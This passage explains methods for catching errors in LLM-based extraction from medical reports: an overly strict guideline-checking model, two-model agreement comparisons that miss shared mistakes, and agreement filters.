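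A checker can also be too strict. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model checked answers against the text of heart guidelines, and only about half of its objections were correct. Two such checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). The system still reduced real errors from 284 to 32 by revising and rechecking the answers that drew objections. An unreliable checker can therefore be useful if a false alarm leads only to another attempt. Neither study dealt with patients' records.

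Another approach is to have two models extract the same fields independently and compare the results. Suppose a finding isn't mentioned in 1,000 reports, and each model wrongly records it as "absent" in 10% of them. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, 190 reports will have at least one wrong answer, and the models will disagree on 180 of them. If both models make the mistake on the same 100 reports, for example because the prompt has no rule for unmentioned findings, the comparison will miss all 100 errors.

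The GreenRFM team applied a 90% agreement filter to its Anhui labels. The filter accepts or rejects a whole field, so it doesn't identify the individual reports that need rechecking. For a rare finding, two models can also pass the filter without agreeing on a single patient who has it.

Comparing two models' answers is more informative if both models can answer "unspecified" and the software doesn't merge any values before the comparison. In Murin's study, merging "no" and "not documented" first would have hidden much of the disagreement between gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-nano.
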